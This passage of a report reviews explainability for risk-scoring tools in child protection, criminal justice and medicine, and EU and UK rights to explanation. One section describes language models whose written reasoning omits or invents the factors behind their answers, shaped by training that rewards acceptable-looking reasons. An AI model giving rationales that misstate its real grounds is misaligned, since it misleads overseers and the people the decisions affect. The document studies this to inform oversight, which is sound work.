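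- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no trade-off, but no inherent advantage for interpretable models in explainability either.
- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network, designed to be interpretable, that did better than simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset. The simplest models may therefore sacrifice some accuracy, but a black box is not the only way to recover it.
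- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, finds that models designed to be as compact as possible take much longer to train. An agency that retrains its tool once a year can probably live with that.

The evidence on reoffending favours Garrett and Rudin. In the Catalan data, one points sheet did practically as well as CatBoost. An agency in another field should build both kinds of model on its own data and compare them.

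Garrett and Rudin conclude that the government should have to justify any use of a black box, because liberty is at stake and black boxes offer no gain in accuracy. Some scholars reply that human judgement is not fully understandable either, and that people can reasonably trust a tool they only partly understand. Garrett and Rudin answer that nobody can tell whether a tool brings real benefits unless they can interpret it. This goes too far, since the Larimer County trial measured injuries to children without giving the teams any reasons for the scores. A better ground for their conclusion is that a tool that helps on average may still leave a defendant unable to answer a particular score.

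### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write both a recommendation and the reasons for it, so the reasons look like a record of how it reached the recommendation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways such reasoning can be unfaithful. It can include factors that played no part in the answer, or leave out factors that did.

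Suppose a council asks a language model whether to investigate a report, and the model recommends a visit, citing a child's bruises. If the model still recommends a visit after someone deletes the bruises from the report, the bruises may not have been the real reason. If changing only the mother's name changes the recommendation, the name mattered, although the written reasons never mentioned it. Researchers use more elaborate versions of these checks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes one study that put hints in the prompt. It also describes a method that removes the information behind a reasoning step from the model itself and measures the effect on the answer.

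According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, a model's written reasoning affects its answer more when a problem needs a lot of computation and when developers have trained the model specifically for reasoning. Larger models without that training often reach answers without relying on the steps they write. Training can also make the stated reasons less faithful, because it rewards reasons that human evaluators find acceptable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that both the answer and the reasons can change when someone runs the same prompt again, so a single test is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

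*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its test, an observer sees a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. The explanations improved the predictions, so they contain information about how the model behaves. But explanations that are useful on average can still leave out the decisive factor in one family's case.

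A model's written rationale in a case file can be a good justification for a decision even though it is not reliable evidence of why the model recommended it. If the rationale cites bruises reported in a doctor's letter, a supervisor can check whether the letter mentions them and whether bruises are a lawful ground for investigating, without knowing anything about the model. But an agency should not cite the rationale as proof that the model ignored a family's ethnicity or income. To test that, the agency would have to change those details in many reports, run each version several times and compare the recommendations.

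The rationale also doesn't record why the worker made the decision. If a worker decides to investigate because of a phone call from the child's school and then pastes in the model's paragraph about bruises, the file will give the wrong reason for the decision, even if everything in it about the bruises is true. Workers should write their own reasons, however briefly, and the file should show which text came from the model.

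## Using explanations to catch errors and bias

Even an explanation that accurately reflects how the model produced its output improves a decision only if the reader follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Researchers have tested whether people do this, but many studies measure something else, such as whether people like the explanation or follow the tool more often.

### Understanding, trust, agreement and correct decisions

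People can understand a tool better without using it differently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read SHAP contributions rewritten as short stories. They understood the model's reasoning much better than participants who saw the raw contributions, but this made no difference to whether they agreed with the model.

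In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much people were told about an automated loan approval system. The amount of information affected whether people felt adequately informed, and those who felt better informed rated the system as more trustworthy. The researchers did not test whether the system deserved this trust.

A high rate of agreement with a tool may be a bad sign. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, ten clinicians used a tool that predicts the need for hospitalisation, and followed it 86 percent of the time on average. The study concludes that they relied on it too much, because they also followed it when it was wrong.

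For a yes-or-no decision, agreement and correct decisions are related like this:

share of correct decisions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the share of the tool's outputs that are right, r is the share of right outputs that people follow, and w is the share of wrong outputs that they follow. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 reports, and workers handle them first without reasons and then with reasons:

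| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the tool | 72% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 76% |

Agreement with the tool rises by 16 percentage points, but over-reliance doubles and the workers make no more correct decisions. If the tool were right about 90 reports, the same change in behaviour would raise correct decisions from 78 to 83 percent. A study could then report that explanations improved accuracy, even though they only made people more willing to follow a tool that was usually right. Studies therefore need to report results for wrong outputs separately.

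Marusich and colleagues found something close to the invented example in an experiment with 320 members of the public. Participants judged, from a short table of facts, whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70 to 75 percent of the time. Three quarters of the participants also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Those who read explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.44). Exploratory results suggest that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

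### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

For well over a year after Allegheny County introduced its child protection screening tool in August 2016, a fault made some database queries return zero when a family did have a record. Workers therefore saw some incorrect scores, though most of these were only slightly wrong. Nobody could ethically have shown workers false scores on purpose to see what would happen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the accident to compare the displayed scores with the correct ones.

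Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have had a higher score, and about 30 percent of the others. Their choices seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led the agency to provide services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

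The tool also put a "mandatory" flag on reports with a very high predicted chance of removal, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close these reports. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports, but 57 percent of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives a fuller analysis, which makes both results less clear-cut. It compares reports with the same correct score and type of allegation, and allows for differences between workers and times of year. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for reports with understated scores as for correctly scored reports. But once investigated, the reports with understated scores also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The fault did not affect reports at random, and these families seem to have been in more trouble than even their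 correct scores implied. Workers evidently recognised serious cases, but they may not have realised that the scores were wrong.

The 2022 version also finds weak evidence of over-reliance. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for reports with a mistaken flag as for similar unflagged reports, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. Only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, too few to be conclusive. Workers might also have investigated to avoid asking a supervisor for approval, not because they believed the score.

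The tool gave no reasons, so the workers must have been using other information. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records in the county's own system, which still displayed them correctly. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the records. The researchers wonder whether people who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well.

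An explanation that listed "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with five would probably have exposed the fault quickly. But the researchers also suggest that workers might have trusted such explanations, stopped opening the records, and so missed more children whose scores were too low.

### The racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions about whom to investigate in the same county, between August 2016 and May 2018, with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The hypothetical policy used the corrected scores, which sometimes differed from those workers had seen.

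| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Workers closed reports on 22 percent of all Black children and 18 percent of all white children when the tool alone would have investigated. The published totals imply that they also investigated about 13 percent of Black children and 19 percent of white children whom the tool would have left out. Both kinds of disagreement narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The tool alone would have produced a wider gap at any threshold from 10 to 20, not only at the 15 used for these figures.

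This is a strong argument against letting the tool decide alone, but it does not show that introducing the tool made screening fairer. The gap was already 11.3 points before the tool came into use, and the county changed other practices around the same time. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which counts reports instead of children, puts the gap at about nine points both before and after.

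A smaller gap also does not prove that workers chose the right families. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, the tool alone would have been right in 51.0 percent of decisions, while workers were right in 46.5 percent. The measure counts an investigation as correct only if the child was later removed from home or was soon reported again. If a worker found an empty fridge and arranged food, and the family then did well, the investigation would count as a mistake. Workers were also looking for immediate danger, not predicting removal. Their lower figure is therefore weak evidence that they decided badly, but it does mean that not all their overrides can be described as corrections.

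In the interviews and observations, workers relied on their own understanding of each case instead of reasons for the score. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody and the caseworker saw no point in investigating the family. In another, the tool recommended closing a report about a mother who was withholding her daughter's mental health medication. The caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before. In a third case, a 15-year-old had badly damaged teeth and had not seen a dentist for five years. The caseworker believed that the dentist had not reported the family because the family was white. An explanation of the score could not have revealed this, because the data do not include reports that nobody made.

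Overrides can also widen a racial gap. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on bail in Kentucky, where the difference in jailing between Black and white defendants grew after judges received risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges in general were more likely to override a low or moderate score if the defendant was Black. The Allegheny workers seem to have reduced the gap because of what they knew and how they worked, so an agency cannot assume its own staff will do the same.

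### Biased models in hospitals

Unlike the Allegheny studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison group given explanations. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used a written history, test results and a chest X-ray to judge whether each patient with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe properly, had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

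Each clinician worked on two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

| | Correct diagnoses | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
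| Normal model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Normal model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the normal one, and explanations did little to reduce it. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the harm.

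*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study with similar results, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a prediction, and then with a highlighted image as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding the image raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had already seen the scans twice.

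However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also warns that clinicians sometimes rely too much on AI when explanations are very reassuring or time is short. So explanations can improve clinical decisions, but a hospital cannot assume that a particular design will do so.

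In a later experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried hiding predictions instead of explaining them. They gave 259 clinicians similar cases and asked which treatments they would give. When the tool was likely to be wrong about a condition, half of the clinicians saw its prediction anyway and the others saw a message that the model "defers to you". These were the results for the conditions on which it was likely to be wrong:

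| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction might mean anything, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

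Real tools would do worse than this because they cannot identify which of their predictions are wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. A child protection agency that hid its less certain scores would need to check whether workers then closed more reports about children in danger.

### Seeing a protected feature or its proxy

A *protected feature* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts decision-makers from using. People hope that explanations will expose tools that rely on protected features. This is most likely to work when the explanation names the feature, because a screener who sees "race" on a list of reasons will probably object at once. But many tools leave race out and use *proxies*, which are other features associated with it.

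The 2023 hospital experiment tested something close to this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the model was using low bone density in patients over 80, which is visible on an X-ray and could serve as a proxy for age. To use that explanation, a clinician had to notice that the model was using bones, recognise that they were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then work out the diagnosis again without being influenced by the prediction. Most clinicians evidently did not complete these steps. A written reason such as "patient is over 80" might have been easier to act on, but the experiment did not include one.

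In child protection, a proxy such as earlier referrals may look like a good reason. Workers in Allegheny County had become suspicious of some features without being given an explanation. Cheng and colleagues quote one who said that poor families score higher because better-off parents use private therapists, whose records the county does not receive.

That theory may be only partly correct. According to the county's documentation, for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. A supervisor pointed out that benefits might still coincide with other records that raise the score, such as mental health treatment. A list of each factor's contribution to the score would have let workers check which of these had happened in each case, provided the list compared the family with a sensible baseline.

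Noticing a suspicious feature does not tell a worker whether the output is wrong. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 12 families on benefits and eight other families. When the tool gives no reasons, workers reject five of the wrong flags in each group. When it lists its reasons, workers become more suspicious if benefits are listed and more trusting if they are not. They still reject ten wrong flags in total, but eight are for families on benefits and two are for the others.

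| | Wrong flags rejected without reasons | Wrong flags rejected with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Families on benefits | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Other families | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Total | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The workers reject ten wrong flags with or without the reasons, but the flags they reject are on different families. An agency that counted only the total would conclude that the reasons had no effect. Workers might also reject more of the correct flags on families who receive benefits, leaving some of their children in danger. Since narrowing a gap between groups doesn't necessarily make decisions better, an agency has to measure both.

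Judges have also corrected some errors more readily than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too short but were more likely to disregard those that were too long. This favours defendants, but it means that checking by judges does not remove errors equally in both directions.

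Combining people's judgement with a tool's is difficult even when they rely on different factors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also describes research that compared online workers' predictions of reoffending with those of COMPAS. The workers and COMPAS systematically relied on different factors, but the researchers could not use those differences to improve the predictions.

### Pooled results

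Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that most of the benefit of AI decision support comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given the prediction alone.

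Haag found no significant difference between lists of contributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report larger gains, so the true average benefit may be smaller than reported. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for visual reasoning tasks, where most of the gain came from the prediction and the additions to it did not differ significantly.

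Explanations may help in some conditions even when they don't help on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that people need practice. They re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI usually did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Participants received the correct answer after each case in only ten of the studies.

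Berger and colleagues measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

A negative value means that the person and the AI together did worse than the more accurate of the two would have done alone. When people received explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (margin of error −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, g was 0.3, but the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

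People may need to see the tool fail several times before they can recognise the kinds of reasons it gives when it is wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence is tentative. Only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Marusich and colleagues told their participants the correct answer after every decision, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Those explanations may have been hard to learn from, since the model wrote a plausible case for its answer whether it was right or wrong.

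Child protection workers rarely get this kind of feedback on new reports, but they could get it by practising on old cases. An agency could include cases where the tool was clearly wrong about a recorded fact, so that the correct answer does not depend on guessing what would have happened to the child.

### Lay participants and professionals

Experiments with online participants, who have little at stake, do not show that professionals will accept whatever a tool recommends. The participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment earned five dollars for about 20 minutes' work and knew nothing about the person they were judging except what was on the screen. A social worker can find out more, for example by phoning the school.

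Professional training is not a reliable safeguard either. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
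|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The study included many more errors than a good tool would make, so it shows how strongly a suggestion can mislead people, not how often this happens in hospitals. Similarly, in the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by ten percentage points among doctors and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. However, among the ten clinicians who followed their tool 86 percent of the time, those with more years of experience agreed with it more often. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but seniority evidently does not make everyone sceptical.

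The Allegheny workers seem to have coped better with wrong outputs than the clinicians did, partly, perhaps, because most of their scores were only slightly wrong, whereas the medical researchers chose or created serious errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests another reason, which is that people are more inclined to ignore software when it forecasts what somebody will do, because they expect such forecasts to fail. Studies of over-reliance have mostly looked at diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the correct answer.

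The workers also had information that the tool lacked or had processed incorrectly, while the clinicians largely saw the same X-rays and test results that the model used. This difference probably matters more than whether someone is a professional. It would also explain why the call and the family's file helped workers in Allegheny County more than highlighted images helped doctors. An agency that replaced the file with a screen explaining the tool's output would take away the workers' best means of catching errors.

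### Reducing over-reliance

People who decide before they see a tool's output have something to compare it with. Caseworkers in Allegheny County made a recommendation before running the tool, which may have helped them resist wrong scores. But the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes the experimental evidence on deciding first as mixed. It can also lead people to dismiss useful information, as the Douglas County teams did when a score surprised them. By contrast, the trial that found fewer injuries to children showed the score before the discussion. Deciding first probably suits tools whose errors are serious and easy to miss, but it requires an extra decision on every case.

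**Showing uncertainty.** Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. In the visual reasoning tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw predicted probabilities were the most accurate and recovered from the most AI errors, although the differences from other formats were not statistically significant. Probabilities are also quick to read, but it is difficult to get people to use them. Teams in both Colorado counties had percentages on their screens but talked about the 1–20 score instead.

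In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from a language model. A permanent reminder that the model could be wrong tended to improve how people relied on it. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. In another part of the experiment, the model's help raised people's accuracy by 10 percent, but they were still 4 percent less accurate than the model alone. Some of them rejected good answers, so a warning that only makes people more suspicious could also do harm.

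People are more likely to check a reason if checking takes less effort than working through the case again. Suppose a tool gives wrong scores on ten of 100 reports, and a worker needs three minutes to find the record behind the main reason for each score. Checking every report takes five hours, so if the worker catches four of the errors, each correction takes 75 minutes. A link that opens the right record in 30 seconds would cut that to about 12 minutes. The highlighted X-rays didn't save time in this way, because a clinician who doubted the model still had to redo the whole diagnosis.

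Requiring checks only when the worker disagrees with the score would save agencies most of the time spent on checks, but it would miss every case in which the worker and the tool had made the same mistake. Also checking a random sample of the cases in which they agree would show how common these shared mistakes are.

Research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites found that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. The effect depends on which decisions they have to answer for, since some Allegheny workers followed scores because they felt watched when they disagreed. If managers ask for reasons only when a worker overrides a score, following it will be easier. Asking for a short reason whether workers follow or override the score would remove that incentive, but it would add a few minutes to each report.

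## Giving reasons to the person affected

Workers in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they had information that the tool lacked. The person affected by a decision often has even more information. A mother knows whether a referral from two years ago was about her children or the family next door, but a screener may not be able to tell from the record. She can only point out a mistake if somebody tells her which records the agency used.

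To respond to a decision, the person affected needs to know that a tool played a part in it, what the tool's output was, which information about them mattered, how much weight the decision-maker gave the output, and how to make their response.

### Two notices for one decision

The invented family from earlier has four earlier referrals and a predicted 35 percent chance that the authorities will remove the child within two years. Suppose a nursery now reports that the child keeps arriving hungry. The agency visits within a day if the predicted chance is 30 percent or more, and otherwise within a week. It might write to the mother:

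> We have decided to assess your family's circumstances. A qualified professional made this decision following our safeguarding procedures, with support from an analytical tool that uses a wide range of factors.

All of this is true, but the mother can do nothing with it. A usable notice would be longer:

> Your son's nursery told us that he arrived hungry three times last week. A social worker will visit you tomorrow to check that he is getting enough to eat. We would have visited whatever our computer score was, but the score is why we are coming tomorrow instead of next week. It uses past records, not what the nursery told us. About 35 in 100 children with records like your son's go into care within two years. We have not decided that he should. The score is high mainly because we have four earlier referrals about your family, dated March 2022, June 2023, January 2025 and May 2025, and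 the average is one. With three referrals, the figure would have been 27 in 100 and we would have come within a week. If any of these referrals is not about your family, you can call the number below or tell the social worker. Someone who took no part in this decision will check the record, recalculate the score and write to you within ten days.

This notice separates the justification for the visit, the nursery's report, from the explanation of the score. It also shows the mother that a single mistaken referral would be worth disputing. The figure of 35 in 100 may frighten her, so an agency should test the wording on parents before using it. Leaving the figure out would be gentler, but she would not know what the agency had concluded about her son.

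The team has to write the sentence about how much the score counted, because no explanation method can supply it. The team may get this wrong, since workers do not always notice when a score has changed their minds, as happened with one screener in Allegheny County. A team that wrote down its view before looking at the score would have better grounds for what it tells the family.

### European rules for automated decisions

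In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most use of personal data outside policing. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and any available information about its source. A risk score about an identifiable person is personal data, so a parent can normally ask for the score and the records used to produce it, even if a social worker made the decision. The parent can also have a wrong record corrected.

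Article 15 also guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, and must usually let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

Most decision support falls outside these rules because a person makes the final decision. The agency then has no clear duty to explain the tool's logic, even if the worker understands the score no better than the family does.

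The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender does not know how the score works and the credit agency would not have made a decision.

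If the same test applied to child protection, the result would depend on how workers used the score. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions in Douglas County, so it would be hard to argue that teams there drew strongly on the scores. Allegheny County's "mandatory" flag would be a closer case, although workers still closed about a third of the flagged reports. The judgment sets no percentage threshold. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the relevant factor is whether the person overseeing the decision has the authority and competence to change it.

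On 27 February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough.

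The Court suggested that a firm might meet the requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the sentence about three referrals in the usable notice. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

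### Separate rules for police data

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies when police, prosecutors or prisons process data to deal with crime. It also restricts solely automated decisions and requires at least the possibility of human intervention. Its right of access lets people ask for their data and its origin, but not for the logic of a decision.

Police can refuse access to protect an investigation, public security or other people, and they need not give their reasons if doing so would defeat the purpose of the refusal. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check the data, but the authority may tell them only that it has made the necessary checks. Unless national law or the rules of a court case provide more, a prisoner with a high reoffending score may have a weaker right to an explanation than a customer turned down by a phone company.

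### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further because Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of a tool's output. A person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For the invented family, the explanation would include the nursery's report and the effect of the score on the timing of the visit. Article 86 does not expressly require the agency to list the referrals.

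The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Human involvement does not take a system off that list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines. However, a checklist that staff wrote by hand would probably not count as an AI system, even if it influenced the decision just as much.

It is less clear when people can start using the Article 86 right to an explanation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Someone who asked for an explanation today would have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before those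 rules apply.

That argument is weak, because the omnibus also exempts systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Catalan prisons, for example, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. If it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and its design does not change significantly, a prisoner may have to wait until August 2030.

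The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to help make decisions about them, although police can rely on their own narrower rules. Without this notice, people may not know to ask for an explanation. The omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027 as well.

Annex III does not mention child protection screening. The closest entry is probably the one that McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes, for systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The Act's preamble explains this entry by referring to people who apply for or receive such help. A family reported to the authorities has usually done neither, and a team that decides whether to investigate is not judging eligibility, so the entry probably does not cover screening. It might if the agency also used the score to decide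 which families get a support worker.

Annex III also covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only if the police, other law enforcement bodies or people acting on their behalf use them. A score that police and social workers share might therefore be covered, while one that only social workers see probably would not be.

A screening tool that an agency uses only to choose whom to investigate therefore probably falls outside Article 86. This is odd, because a family refused a benefit on the basis of a tool's output could demand an explanation, but a family under investigation for neglect could not. The Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it. Its final guidelines, due by August 2027, may settle the question. Meanwhile, a parent can still request the score and the records under Article 15 of the GDPR.

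### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to take significant decisions automatically, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

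These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. They would probably still apply if an official approved every recommendation without reading the file, but almost certainly not if a team discussed each report for 12 minutes, as in Douglas County.

Asylum decisions can fall outside these rules. An official makes each decision with help from the Home Office tool that summarises interviews. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the lawyers write that, as they understand it, the Home Office does not tell asylum seekers that it uses the tool. In the pilot, 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate, and officials could not click through from a summary to the passage it came from. The applicant may be the only person who would notice at once that a summary had put an arrest in the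 wrong year, but has no chance to check it.

People facing a ban from working with children or vulnerable adults have much better rights. According to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *Information for individuals that have been referred to DBS*, when the service thinks a ban may be appropriate, it writes to the person and encloses all the documents it used. The person has eight weeks to challenge the findings or argue that a ban would be disproportionate. Anyone the service then bars has three months to ask a tribunal for permission to appeal, on the ground that the service made a mistake of law or fact.

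This process is the same however much of the work software did. The teaching assistant in the earlier example, whose AI summary falsely said she had admitted hitting a child, could look through the documents and reply that she had never said this. She could not use the process to dispute convictions, police cautions or the findings of certain official bodies, because the service has to treat these as facts.

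The guidance predates the AI summaries and does not mention them. The service should enclose the summary with the documents. If the caseworker read the invented admission first, the teaching assistant may need to see it to understand why the letter is written as if she had confessed.

### Reasons to withhold

The usable notice names the nursery, which may be safe because nurseries are expected to report concerns. If the child's grandmother had made the report, naming her could end her contact with the child and discourage other relatives from coming forward. Leaving out her name may not be enough, since a date could identify her if she only visits in August. The law has long protected such informants, and the House of Lords confirmed this in 1977 in the case of a mother who had sued a children's charity to find out who reported her.

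An explanation can also put a child or parent in danger. If the tool uses records of requests for a place in a women's refuge, a violent man could learn from a list of reasons sent to the family home that his partner plans to leave.

Under UK law, except in Scotland, agencies can refuse a parent's request for "child abuse data" about their child if disclosure would not be in the child's best interests. The term covers information about whether a child may be at risk of abuse, so it could well include a risk score. An agency can therefore sometimes withhold the score that prompted a visit, but it has to consider the particular child and cannot refuse every parent automatically.

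Investigators also have reason for secrecy because a trafficker who learned that software had linked his adverts through a phone number would change the number. British police can omit the usual safeguards for a solely automated decision if applying them would harm an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Agencies also worry that people will manipulate a tool once they know how it works. This is a good reason to keep secret how a tool assesses adverts, because a trafficker can rewrite an advert in minutes. It is a poor reason to hide the use of a family's past referrals, because a parent cannot undo them. A more serious concern is that a mother who learns that mental health treatment raises her score may stop getting it. But parents may hear this from each other anyway, and the agency could avoid the problem by removing treatment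 from the score's inputs.

Agencies seldom have to choose between telling people everything and telling them nothing:

| Reason to withhold | What the agency could still disclose |
|---|---|
| A grandmother made the report | The kind of harm alleged and roughly when |
| A request for a refuge place raised the score | The earlier referrals to both parents, and the full reasons to the mother alone, in a safe place |
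| Police are investigating linked adverts | The match and the evidence for it, once disclosure can no longer harm the investigation |

A points sheet is easier to explain than a complicated model, but it is harder to explain only in part, because the person affected can sometimes work out what the agency left out. Suppose the invented points sheet is public and gives six points for a refuge request. If the agency tells the man that he scored 30 points but lists reasons that add up to only 24, he can look up what the missing six points are for. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold the total as well.

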